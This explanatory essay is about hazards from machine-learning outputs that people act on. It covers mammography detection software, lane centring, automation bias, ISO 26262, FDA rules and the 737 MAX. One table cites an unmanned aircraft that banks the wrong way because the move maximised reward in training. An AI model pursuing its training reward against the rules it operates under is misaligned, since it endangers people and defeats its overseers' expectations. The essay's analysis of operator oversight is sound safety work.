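# Hazards from machine-learning outputs that human operators act on

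## How a model's output reaches harm through a person

A machine-learning model is a program that engineers fit to examples instead of writing out its rules by hand. Such models now work in hospitals, cars, cockpits and control rooms, where a mistake can injure someone. Often, a person can still prevent the injury. For example, a doctor decides what happens to a patient after software marks an X-ray, and a driver can turn back a steering wheel that software has turned slightly. The *operator* is the person who sees the model's output and whose action or inaction decides whether harm follows. The *output* is whatever the model gives the operator, which may be a label, a score, a mark on an image, an alert, a recommendation or a steering action. The absence of an alert is also an output, because people draw conclusions from it.

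Engineers cannot simply remove a model's mistakes. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), machine-learning components have significant error rates, partly because sensors give an incomplete picture (a camera cannot see around a corner, for example) and partly because learning from data is statistical by nature. Designers therefore choose an accuracy target by weighing the collection of more training data against handling the remaining errors elsewhere in the design. When a model advises a person, that person usually has to deal with those errors, so which errors are dangerous depends on what people do with them.

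### A mark on a mammogram

In breast cancer screening, expert clinicians known as readers examine mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, and decide whether to recall a woman for further tests. Some readers use computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks areas where it finds possible signs of cancer. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (2009), Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues drew on their case study of CAD to trace how such a tool can make its users' decisions worse.

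The software analyses the mammogram and marks suspicious areas on it with *prompts*. The reader looks at the tissue under each prompt and judges whether it could be cancer. The reader then decides whether to recall the woman, and the clinic acts on that decision. If she has cancer and the clinic does not recall her, the disease keeps growing until someone finds it some other way.

Breast screening with computer prompts can fail at any step. The software may miss a cancer and leave it unmarked, though the reader still has the whole X-ray and may find the cancer anyway. Or the software may mark the cancer correctly but surround it with obviously false prompts, leading the reader to dismiss them all. A reader may also assume that an image without prompts is probably clear and search it less thoroughly. Prompts are meant only to draw attention, so a reader who had already decided to recall a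 woman should not switch to "no recall" after seeing them, but readers can break this rule. A programme that recalls too many healthy women may be unable to cope with those who have cancer, so a false prompt on one woman's image can delay another woman's care.

Alberdi and colleagues propose these as plausible routes, based on their own findings and earlier literature, and do not claim to know how often each occurs. They found that CAD reduced errors by some readers on some cases and increased errors by some readers on other cases. Earlier studies, which looked at averages, had concluded that it either helped or made no difference.

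### A steering command

Lane centring keeps a car in its lane by steering continuously. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US road-safety regulator, describes a generic version. Cameras or other sensors find the lane markings. A control module works out the path the car should follow, compares it with the car's position and heading, and requests a correction from the steering system, which combines the request with the driver's own steering. Displays, chimes or vibrations tell the driver that the function is on or that it is time to take over. Sensors, for instance in the steering wheel, check whether the driver is still paying attention. In a Level 2 car, which controls steering and speed together, the driver must watch the road at all times.

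A mammogram prompt has no effect until a reader acts on it, but a steering command takes effect immediately. The driver has to act to stop it, so a driver who does nothing has in effect approved it.

Some designs cap the steering force so that the driver can overpower it by hand (Becker and colleagues give 3 newton-metres as an example). With such a cap, the weak point is the driver's time and attention rather than strength. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which inattentive drivers took about 0.7 seconds to steer after a lane-departure warning, and others in which drivers took roughly ten seconds to return their attention to the road. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 19 metres in 0.7 seconds and nearly 280 metres in ten. If the function switches itself off because the driver has stopped paying attention, the handover fails completely and nobody steers for a while.

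The crash of a Tesla Model X on a highway in Mountain View, California, on 23 March 2018 followed this path. The car was running on Autopilot, Tesla's partial driving automation. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), the car was approaching a gore, the paved wedge between the main lanes and an exit ramp, when it moved left and entered it. According to GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*, a trade-press account of the findings, the system had lost the lane lines and begun to follow other lines to the left. About 3.5 seconds before the crash, it picked up a "high-confidence" line again, with the car nearly centred between the two painted borders of the gore. The collision warning gave no alert, the automatic emergency braking did not activate, and the driver neither braked nor steered.

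The NTSB found that the probable cause was Autopilot steering the car into the gore because of the system's limitations, combined with the driver's lack of response. It attributed that lack of response to distraction, likely from a game on his phone, and to overreliance on the automation. It also faulted the car's monitoring of driver engagement as ineffective. The crash probably would not have happened if the car had steered correctly or the driver had been paying attention.

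### Component errors, hazards and operator errors

Safety engineers distinguish component errors from hazards. A *component error* is a gap between a component's actual output and its correct output. A *hazard* is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm. Becker and colleagues similarly define a hazard as a system state that leads to a loss when it coincides with particular adverse conditions in the environment. For example, a car drifting out of its lane is in a hazardous state, but whether the drift injures anyone depends on what is in the next lane. Becker and colleagues identify five hazards for lane centring, including two in which the car leaves its lane because of too little or too much steering, and one in which the handover between driver and system is muddled. Their analysis does not cover perception failures in which the electronics work as designed, although these are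 the errors one would most expect from a learned model.

*Hazard contribution* links the two ideas. It is the way a component's output helps bring the system into a hazardous state. A component error doesn't always lead to a hazard. If the software leaves a cancer unmarked but the reader spots it, no hazard results. A hazard can also occur when the mark itself is correct, as when the reader dismisses it as one more false alarm and the woman goes home with an undetected cancer.

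In *Automation*, a report to NASA on simulated flying, Skitka separates two kinds of operator error. In an *omission error*, the operator misses a problem because the system did not point to it. In a *commission error*, the operator follows a wrong output against the available evidence, or without checking that evidence. Both can come from *automation bias*, the tendency to give an automated output more weight than the other available evidence warrants. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, quotes an older, narrower definition from Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues are a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This definition implies that operators err because they stop looking for information, an explanation that Alberdi and colleagues think covers only some cases.

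Skitka's experiment shows how often people can err when they rely on an automated aid. Eighty students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told this group that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right. On six of the 100 events the aid stayed silent, and the students who had it missed an average of 2.44, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On another six events the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments. The students followed it an average of 3.92 times, and only one of them never did. The group with the aid still did better over the whole session, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the other group.

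The participants were students doing a simplified task, so the rates can't be assumed to hold for pilots. The comparison group makes the result useful because an operator who misses something with the aid may have missed it without the aid too. Without the comparison group's 0.18, we couldn't tell how many of the misses the aid caused. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* made the same kind of comparison for software that warns of dangerous prescriptions. Participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software failed to raise an alert than participants did without the software.

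Two further terms describe behaviour that may be right or wrong. *Compliance* is acting because the system warns, and *reliance* is refraining from action because it does not. Alberdi and colleagues, who take these terms from the human-factors researcher Meyer, say that undue compliance leads to what Skitka calls commission errors, and undue reliance to omission errors. The case of the driver in Mountain View resembles both. He let a wrong steering command stand with the road in front of him, which looks like commission, but no alarm had sounded, which looks like omission. The terms were developed for warnings and advice, and they fit less well where the output is itself an action.

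### Accurate outputs that are still hazardous

*Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) classifies outputs by whether they are expected and whether they are accurate. An output is *expected* if the component performs in operation at least as well as it did in validation, and unexpected if nobody anticipated it or saw it in validation. It is *accurate* if it is close enough to a reference value, such as the ground truth, and inaccurate otherwise. The combinations give four *hazard contribution modes*, two of which involve accurate outputs, so an output doesn't have to be wrong to contribute to a hazard. An output belongs to one of these modes only if it can bring the wider system into a hazardous state.

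| Mode | Example from Smith and colleagues | How it becomes hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | A lane-keeping function correctly measures the distance to lane markings, but these are old markings that road crews have removed | The car may leave its real lane |
| Expected with error | Sensor errors make the lane boundary seem farther away than it is | A correction meant to keep the car in lane takes it out |
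| Unexpected and accurate | An unmanned aircraft, meeting another head-on, banks left, a move that maximised reward in training, where the rules of the air require both to bank right | The two aircraft may turn into each other |
| Unexpected with error | A detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background | The car does not brake |

Smith and colleagues remark that removed lane markings can confuse even experienced human drivers. If so, a driver supervising the function may well be misled by the same paint at the same moment and see nothing to correct. The Mountain View case was somewhat similar. The car was well centred relative to the paint but badly out of position relative to where traffic is supposed to go, so whether its output was accurate depends on which reference one uses.

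Smith and colleagues also illustrate why the size of an error does not determine whether it is hazardous. They place accuracy bounds around the ideal value and, outside those, a looser limit set by the system's requirements. An output between the two is inaccurate but acceptable in operation, and an output past the looser limit has failed. The *safety threshold* is a separate line, and an output on its far side can put the system into a hazardous state. In their illustration, this line runs through the accurate region, so one accurate output falls on the unsafe side and one inaccurate output falls on the safe side.

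Deciding where the line should go is difficult. Smith and colleagues assume that engineers can define safe limits for the whole system, derive the component's limit from those, and assign the component its proper share. In their illustration, they treat the two limits as the same and place the line arbitrarily, and they don't cover how to find it. They also say that a component's contribution often depends on other components and their interactions, but that this analysis is "not in scope", which is reasonable for a short paper on classifying outputs.

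The miss rate that a system can tolerate from its software depends on the operator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a screening programme accepts one missed cancer in 100, and that readers never dismiss a correct prompt from the software. The *catch rate* is the share of the software's misses that readers find for themselves. If it is 90%, the software may miss ten cancers in 100 and the programme still meets its limit. At 50%, the software may miss only two. If readers have come to expect prompts and search so much less that they find just one unmarked cancer in five, the software may miss only 1.25. In general, the tolerable miss rate is the system's limit divided by one minus the catch rate. The software and the X-rays are identical in all three cases, so nobody can work out the tolerable miss rate by testing the software alone. In the last case, the software's own behaviour also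 helped to set the catch rate.

Which output errors, then, should count as hazardous when a person acts on the output? Engineers and researchers have answered in three ways:

- The operator is a safeguard, and an error counts only to the extent that people cannot correct it in time.
- The operator's errors depend on the output, so an error counts for more when it draws people into a mistake they would not have made alone.
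- The hazard lies in the interaction, so no list of output errors can settle the matter apart from the people, displays and procedures around the model.

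## The view that the operator is a safeguard

On this view, engineers can put little effort into errors that nearly every operator catches in time, and should focus mostly on errors that operators cannot see or cannot stop.

One argument for the view is that the operator can have information the model lacks. A model uses only the inputs its designers gave it, while a clinician can talk to the patient and a driver can see a police officer waving traffic into the oncoming lane. With this separate evidence, an operator can notice that an output makes no sense, even if the operator is no more accurate than the model on average.

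For example, with invented numbers, if a model is wrong in one case in 100 and the operator misses one in 20 of those errors, an error goes uncaught in one case in 2,000. Without the operator, engineers would have to cut the model's error rate twentyfold to match that, which may cost far more than keeping a person in charge of the decision.

The multiplication only works if the "one in 20" is the operators' error rate on the model's wrong outputs, not on ordinary cases. An X-ray that is hard for the software may also be hard for the person reading it, who will then miss more of the software's errors than her overall record suggests. Operators also sometimes overrule a correct output, which reduces the benefit of having an operator. Still, an operator who catches only half of the wrong outputs halves the harm from them. An analyst who ignores this overstates the danger of the tool and may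 keep a useful one out of service.

The practical problem is deciding how much credit operators deserve as a safeguard and what evidence would justify it. Regulators and standards bodies have addressed this for cars and medical software, and their answers differ.

### Controllability in road vehicles

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Analysts who follow it list the malfunctions that could lead to a hazard, such as unintended steering, and rate each resulting event on three scales. *Severity* runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries). *Exposure* is how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, with E4 as the highest class. *Controllability* is an estimate of how likely the driver is to avoid the harm by reacting in time. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262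 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), it runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). Analysts assume an average driver in suitable condition and with standard training.

The three ratings together determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets how strict the safety requirements are. Adding the three numbers reproduces the standard's table. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. For lower sums, ordinary quality management is enough.

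A lane-centring function could suddenly steer hard towards the next lane at motorway speed. People could die, so the severity is S3. Many cars spend much of their time on motorways, so the exposure is E4. If drivers can't hold the wheel against the motor, the controllability is C3, the sum is 10 and the function needs ASIL D. If the designers cap the steering force and the analysts conclude that practically any driver can hold the car in its lane, they rate the event C1 ("simply controllable"), the sum falls to 8 and ASIL B is enough. The crash would be just as deadly if nobody countered the steering, and the car is on the motorway just as often, so the two-level drop is entirely due to what the analysts believe about drivers.

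Engineers usually take C1 to mean that at least 99% of drivers can avoid the harm, and C2 ("normally controllable") to mean that at least 90% can. A test in which 20 out of 20 drivers succeed is not enough to show either. If a share *p* of all drivers can control the event, the chance that *n* drivers picked at random all succeed is *pⁿ*. A tester who sees no failures can rule out, at 95% confidence, any share for which *pⁿ* is below 0.05. With 20 drivers, this rules out shares below 0.05 to the power of 1/20, which is about 0.86, so the tester can claim only that at least 86% of drivers would succeed.

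| Controllability class | Drivers who can avoid the harm | ASIL for an S3, E4 event | Drivers to test, with no failures, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable | Under 90% | D | None |
| C2, normally controllable | At least 90% | C | 29 |
| C1, simply controllable | At least 99% | B | 299 |

If a single driver fails, the test needs 473 drivers instead of 299. These numbers also hold only if the people in the test resemble drivers on the road, which is hard to arrange. Volunteers expect something to happen, and a fault can surprise each of them only once, so putting 30 people through the same fault ten times each would not give 299 useful trials.

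Guidance on such tests exists. RESPONSE's *Code of Practice*, funded by the European Commission, gave manufacturers a way to develop and assess driver-assistance systems with the aim of full driver controllability. Manufacturers had previously lacked clear targets for how drivers should interact with these systems. The *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation of ADAS* (2009), from the European car makers' association ACEA, has annexes on running tests with subjects and setting pass-fail criteria. But whatever the procedure, a test of a few dozen people can't show that a failure is as rare as one driver in 100.

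The credit also shrinks as cars do more of the driving. According to *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020), drivers will be less available to help as automation increases, which will move some systems to higher ASILs. For cars at automation level 3 or above, in which the driver need not always watch the road, *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* puts controllability at C3 in general, since the person in the car may be unable to take any control. In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) propose keeping controllability but basing it on the system's own ability to fall back to a safe state and other road users' ability to anticipate what the car will do, instead of on the driver. Three of them work at Torc Robotics, a Daimler Truck subsidiary, so they may have a practical interest in a standard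 that still gives some credit when no driver is present.

In a Level 2 car, the driver is present and formally in charge, so analysts can still count the driver's ability to control the car as a safeguard. But the definition of controllability assumes a driver in suitable condition, and the driver in the Mountain View crash was probably looking at his phone.

### The FDA's test of independent review

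Medical software in the United States faces a different test, which puts no number on the clinician. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software that helps clinicians to diagnose or treat disease can count as one. In 2016 Congress excluded some of this software from the definition of a device. Software qualifies if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces.
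2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, for instance a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its developer intends it to let those professionals independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when they decide about a patient.

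The fourth criterion treats the operator as a safeguard. The guidance now in force is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version from 6 January. The FDA's earlier interpretation of the criteria, published in 2022, drew criticism, according to *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a note by the law firm Covington.

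In its current guidance, the FDA recommends that developers tell clinicians in plain language what the software is for, which patients it suits and what inputs it needs. Developers should also describe how they built the algorithm, what data they used and how well the algorithm performed in validation, so that clinicians can judge whether the results apply to their own patients. The output for each patient should include anything that might undermine the recommendation, such as missing or corrupted data.

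The clinician also needs time to review the basis of a recommendation. The FDA does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions meets the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have that time. It also cites automation bias, noting that people over-rely on automated suggestions more when they must act urgently. According to the National Law Review, the agency's statement that it will weigh both time pressure and the level of automation under this criterion is new in 2026. Urgency also matters in one of the FDA's examples for the third criterion. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules on software that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it treats the same software as a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

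The FDA's test has one clear advantage over a controllability rating because it addresses why an operator might catch an error. A clinician who can see that the software used last year's kidney results has a way to notice that its recommended dose is wrong. The test's weakness is that developers need not measure anything. The criterion concerns what the developer intends and supplies, and the FDA says only that some developers may need usability testing. A clinician may have the full explanation available and never open it. Knowing that the software passed is not enough to work out a tolerable miss rate for it.

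This argument does not apply to the mammogram software. The software analyses images, so it fails the first criterion and remains a device no matter how easily the reader can check its prompts.

The FDA is considering a more graded approach to devices built on generative AI. Its staff published a discussion paper in August 2026 that assesses a device by how much it does, from giving information to acting autonomously, and by how bad the consequences are when someone relies on a wrong output, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Continuous supervision by a clinician would count in the device's favour but would not exempt it. The paper does not commit the FDA to this approach.

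### Call screeners who saw wrong scores

It is hard to test whether operators catch wrong outputs in real cases, because deliberately giving professionals false advice would be unethical. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced such advice by accident. Call workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether to "screen in" a report of possible neglect or abuse, which means sending it for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that summarises hundreds of items of administrative data in a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool also labels some cases as mandatory screen-ins, which a worker can screen out only with a supervisor's approval.

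For a time, some of the database queries behind the scores wrongly returned zeros. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used data on 11,802 referrals to recalculate the scores the tool should have displayed and compare them with what workers saw and did. They found the errors were often mild, but some were large enough to attach the mandatory label to the wrong cases or omit it from cases that should have had it.

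Workers paid attention to the tool but did not follow it blindly. Before the county introduced it, they screened in 58% of the cases that would have earned the mandatory label, and afterwards they screened in 71%. But cases that deserved the label went to investigation at about the same rate whatever score appeared on the screen, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. Within that range, investigators later opened a case for more than half of the screened-in families whose score was too low and for 15% of the rest, so the workers seem to have been responding to real signs of risk.

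Workers were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They clearly screened in fewer of the overestimated cases only in the highest band. They screened in 66% of all cases with the mandatory label, and still 57% of those that carried it by mistake.

De-Arteaga and colleagues measured error against the score that the model would have given with correct data, and a case that belonged just under the cut-off may still have deserved an investigation, so the 57% does not imply a catch rate of 43%. We also don't know what the same workers would have done with the same cases and no label. The study does establish that the workers' decisions tracked the correct score better than the score they were shown, which could not have happened if they had relied on the tool alone.

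An operator's value as a safeguard can depend on the direction of the error. If operators catch underestimates more reliably than overestimates, engineers should estimate a separate catch rate for each and tolerate fewer errors of the kind operators miss more often, after allowing for how much harm each kind does. The pattern also varies between settings. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of human errors in sentencing recommendations in Maryland, which found that judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high and to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

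De-Arteaga and colleagues studied past records and could not vary the conditions, so their explanations of why the workers did so well are tentative. They think it helped that workers still heard the call and could open the original records, where the data that the tool had misread were correct. The workers had also learned the job without a score, and the researchers ask whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well. These conditions are close to what the FDA asks for, except that the tool did not explain its scores. An explanation might have exposed the zeros, but the researchers suspect that workers might instead have trusted it and stopped looking at the original records. If they are right, some of the material that developers supply to help clinicians check a recommendation could lead them to check less.

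### Crew response and the Boeing 737 MAX

The best-known failure of operator credit involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX, a flight-control function that used ordinary rule-based software rather than machine learning. During manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down if the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, became too high. A reading from either of two sensors was enough to trigger it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. A separate pair of cutout switches disabled the automatic movement.

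Boeing did consider what would happen if MCAS acted when it should not, and the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) sets out its reasoning. Boeing assumed that crews would readily recognise the unwanted movement, be able to counter it without exceptional skill or strength, act immediately to relieve the forces on the controls, and follow their memorised procedures. These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and Boeing used them for all its models. Because it expected pilots to respond this way, Boeing classed the hazard as "major", which is below "hazardous" and "catastrophic" and brings weaker safety requirements. A controllability rating of C1 likewise weakens the safety requirements for a car.

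Boeing also tested the assumptions by putting pilots in a simulator and moving the stabiliser as MCAS would have moved it. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt heavier controls and noticed the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate faults that might cause the movement, such as a false sensor reading, because it wanted to study how pilots responded whatever the cause.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. The false reading triggered MCAS and set off the stick shaker (a stall warning that vibrates the control column) and alerts about airspeed and altitude. The crew countered the nose-down movement more than 20 times in six minutes without using the cutout switches. All 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, a similar fault struck Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. Its crew apparently moved the switches to cutout,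 but the aircraft was still badly out of trim, and the switches seem to have been back on shortly before impact. All 157 people on board died.

A third crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight. They used the cutout switches, put them back, saw the problem return, used them again and landed safely. Three crews are too few to estimate a catch rate, but the NTSB found that even the crew that landed safely did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

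The safety case used the wrong probability. Pilots may well be likely to stop a runaway stabiliser in an otherwise quiet cockpit. But the safety case needed the probability that they would stop one caused by a broken sensor that was also triggering many other warnings. Suppose, for illustration, that pilots stop 95% of runaways in the simulator but only 50% amid the alarms. The share they fail to stop rises from 5% to 50%, so an analyst who used the simulator figure would understate the danger tenfold.

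Defenders of operator credit can fairly reply that Boeing gave credit on bad evidence, and that this is no reason to give none. The NTSB's recommendations are consistent with that reply. The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a fault when they assume an immediate and correct response, and to change designs, procedures or training where pilots might respond differently. It also asked for validated methods of testing such assumptions. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had found no method for estimating how likely human error was with a particular design. The NTSB did not ask anyone to assess aircraft as though the pilots were absent, and doing so would ignore the crew who landed safely.

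The reply does make credit for the operator harder to justify. An analyst has to measure the catch rate for each kind of fault while reproducing the fault's other effects on the operator's surroundings, and supporting a claim of 99% takes hundreds of people. A claim that operators catch half of the errors needs far fewer, since five successes in a row are enough at 95% confidence. A manufacturer with modest evidence can therefore still claim modest credit, and should design the rest of the system to match.

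It is also harder to measure how often operators catch errors when the errors come from learned models. Boeing could have listed the ways an angle-of-attack sensor fails and simulated each one. Engineers can't do that for the outputs that Smith and colleagues call unexpected, because nobody foresaw them or encountered them in validation. Any catch rate for those errors is an extrapolation from errors that someone had already thought of.

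## The view that the operator's errors depend on the output

An operator may fail to catch a wrong output, but seeing the output may also make her worse at the job, so that she misses something she would have found alone. Analysts who account for this possibility attribute the extra mistakes to the output. For each kind of system error, they need to measure how often operators go wrong when the system makes that error and how often similar operators go wrong on the same cases without the system. A catch rate gives them only the first measurement.

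### The simulator studies that named automation bias

The idea comes from research on cockpits. By the 1990s flight computers were calculating routes and diagnosing faults as well as flying the aircraft, and a group including Kathleen Mosier and the psychologist Linda Skitka, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, studied the errors pilots made when relying on them. The term "automation bias" appeared in the subtitle of *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, though Alberdi and colleagues credit it to *Automation Bias* (1998), also by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues.

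In that study, pilots of aircraft with computer displays made both omission and commission errors in simulated flights designed to allow them. Varying how accountable the pilots were for their performance made no significant difference, but pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other cues and less likely to make errors. Mosier and colleagues found this pattern only in a later look at the data, so careful pilots may both check more and feel more responsible. Pilots were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there, so an operator's own account of what she checked is weak evidence that she checked it.

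Skitka designed her experiment with students to test the group's assumption that automation made people less vigilant. She counted an event as missed only if the student pressed no button at all, so the extra misses by students with the aid can't have come from noticing an event and pressing the wrong button.

Her questionnaire makes it hard to attribute the errors to blind trust in the aid. The aid announced 94% of events and its recommendations were right 94% of the time, but students estimated these figures at about 81% and 82% on average. They believed that nearly one recommendation in five was wrong and knew that the gauges were always right, yet they still followed the aid about two times in three when the gauges contradicted it. The aid also did not leave them more attention for the joystick, since they tracked the target no better than the other group and found the session just as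 difficult.

Students with the aid responded correctly to 83 of the 88 events where it worked properly, and students without it responded correctly to 72. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), an account of the published version of this research, called for "alarm bells of concern" about cockpit design. That reaction is reasonable only if the events an aid misses are much more dangerous than the ones it helps with, because otherwise the students were better off with it.

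Students have little at stake in a simulated flight, though, and may not bother to check. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used paid online workers on tasks that meant nothing to them. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks suited to them, and the studies of this kind that did find bias had much weaker evidence. The next studies are a fairer test because they involve mammogram readers, who are experts doing their own job.

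### A formula for the operator and the software together

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, showed how to calculate the failure rate of a mammogram reader and detection software as one system. They first modelled the system as its designers intended it to work. The reader and the software each search the image, and the search fails only if both miss the cancer. If they fail independently, the chance of a failed search is the product of their miss rates, and this calculation supports the safeguard view.

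They abandoned this model for three reasons. Some images are hard for both the software and the reader. Readers may not search first and judge afterwards, so there may be no separate search to measure. Readers may also judge a suspicious patch differently depending on whether they noticed it themselves or the software pointed it out.

Their replacement drops all of these assumptions. It covers only women who have cancer, so every failure is a missed cancer, and it uses these symbols:

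- *Mf* (machine fails): the software does not mark the signs of cancer.
- *Ms* (machine succeeds): the software marks them.
- *Hf* (human fails): the reader, who has seen the software's output, does not recall the woman. Her decision is final, so this is also the failure of the whole system.
- *x*: a class of similar cases, such as "easy" or "difficult".
- *p(x)*: the share of all cases that belong to class *x*.

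A vertical bar means "given that", so P(Hf | Mf, x) is the chance that the reader fails on a case of class *x* when the software has failed on it. The system's failure rate is then

P(Hf) = Σ p(x) × [P(Mf | x) × P(Hf | Mf, x) + P(Ms | x) × P(Hf | Ms, x)]

where Σ means adding up over all the classes. Inside the brackets, the first product covers cases on which the software failed and the second covers cases on which it succeeded.

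Strigini and colleagues illustrate this with numbers that they call realistic in size but that don't describe any particular product.

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in real screening | 90% | 10% |
| Software misses the cancer | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses it after the software has missed it | 18% | 90% |
| Reader misses it after the software has marked it | 14% | 40% |
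| System misses it | 14.3% | 60.5% |

For difficult cancers the sum is 0.41 × 0.90 + 0.59 × 0.40 = 0.605. Weighting the two classes by their shares gives an overall miss rate of 18.9%.

Suppose that engineers can cut the software's misses tenfold, but only for one class. Easy cancers are nine times as common, so they look like the better choice. Yet improving the software on easy cancers lowers the system's miss rate only to 18.7%, and improving it on difficult ones lowers it to 17.1%. The reason is in the difference between the two reader rows, which Strigini and colleagues call *t(x)*:

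t(x) = P(Hf | Mf, x) − P(Hf | Ms, x)

It is 0.04 for easy cancers, where readers do about equally well whatever the software does, and 0.5 for difficult ones. With *t(x)*, the formula becomes

P(Hf) = Σ p(x) × [P(Hf | Ms, x) + P(Mf | x) × t(x)]

The first term is the system's minimum miss rate. Even if the software never missed a cancer, the system would still miss 16.6% of them, because readers sometimes dismiss correct marks. The second term gives the share of failures associated with each kind of software error. Out of 100 cancers, the software misses 6.3 easy ones and 4.1 difficult ones. Multiplying by *t(x)* gives about 0.25 and 2.05 extra misses by the system, so software misses on difficult cancers are rarer but add about eight times as many system misses.

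Averaging across the two classes would hide this. The software misses 10.4% of cancers overall, and *t(x)* averages 0.086. Multiplying those two averages and adding the floor gives 17.5%, but the true figure is 18.9%. The gap is the covariance between the software's failures and the reader's dependence on it, which is positive here because the software fails most often where its failures affect the reader most.

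The formula cannot show why *t(x)* is large. Readers may rely on the software. Alternatively, a class labelled "difficult" may mix images that are easy for both the readers and the software with others that are nearly impossible for both, in which case readers would fail together with the software even if they ignored it. Strigini and colleagues point out that even a *t(x)* of zero doesn't prove that the software has no effect, since it could distract readers equally whether it is right or wrong. Telling these possibilities apart requires showing the same images to readers who don't have the software.

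### Cancers that the software left unmarked

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied how readers' errors depend on the software's output in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. They started with data from a British trial in which 50 readers each judged 180 cases, once with detection software and once without it. The trial had found no significant average effect of the software. But the software had missed only about 16 of the 60 cancers, too few to estimate how readers behave after a miss.

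The researchers assembled 60 new cases, 30 of them cancers. They chose the cases so that the software had failed on 20 of the cancers, marking only the wrong places on 11 and nothing on nine. They kept the set as similar as they could to the earlier sets and did not tell the readers that the software would do worse. Twenty readers from the trial judged the cases with the software's output and recalled only 52% of the cancers, far fewer than the researchers had expected. To check whether the cases were simply hard, the researchers gave them to 19 other readers without the software, who recalled 68% of the cancers.

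| Cases | Correct decisions with the software | Correct decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers, marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| 12 healthy women, with marks | 92% | 87% |
| 18 healthy women, no marks | 94% | 88% |

An analyst who knows only that unaided readers find 68% of the cancers in this set would expect them to miss 32 of 100 cancers like the nine that the software left unmarked. But unaided readers found only 46% of the unmarked cancers, so they would miss 54 of the 100. Readers who had the software's output found 21%, so they would miss 79.

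The increase from 32 to 54 reflects shared difficulty, because the cancers the software failed to mark were also harder for people to find. This increase would occur even if the readers had never seen the software. The increase from 54 to 79 is the apparent influence of the software. A supporter of the safeguard view can account for both increases by measuring the catch rate on the cases the software gets wrong, with the software switched on. That gives 21%, which is the right figure for the total risk. But it doesn't separate the 54 cancers that readers would have missed anyway from the 25 they missed only with the software, and a hospital deciding whether to buy the software needs to know about the 25.

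Using the average rate causes a large error. In the earlier example of a programme that accepts one missed cancer in 100, the software can miss up to 3.1 cancers in 100 if operators catch 68% of its misses, but only 1.3 if they catch 21%.

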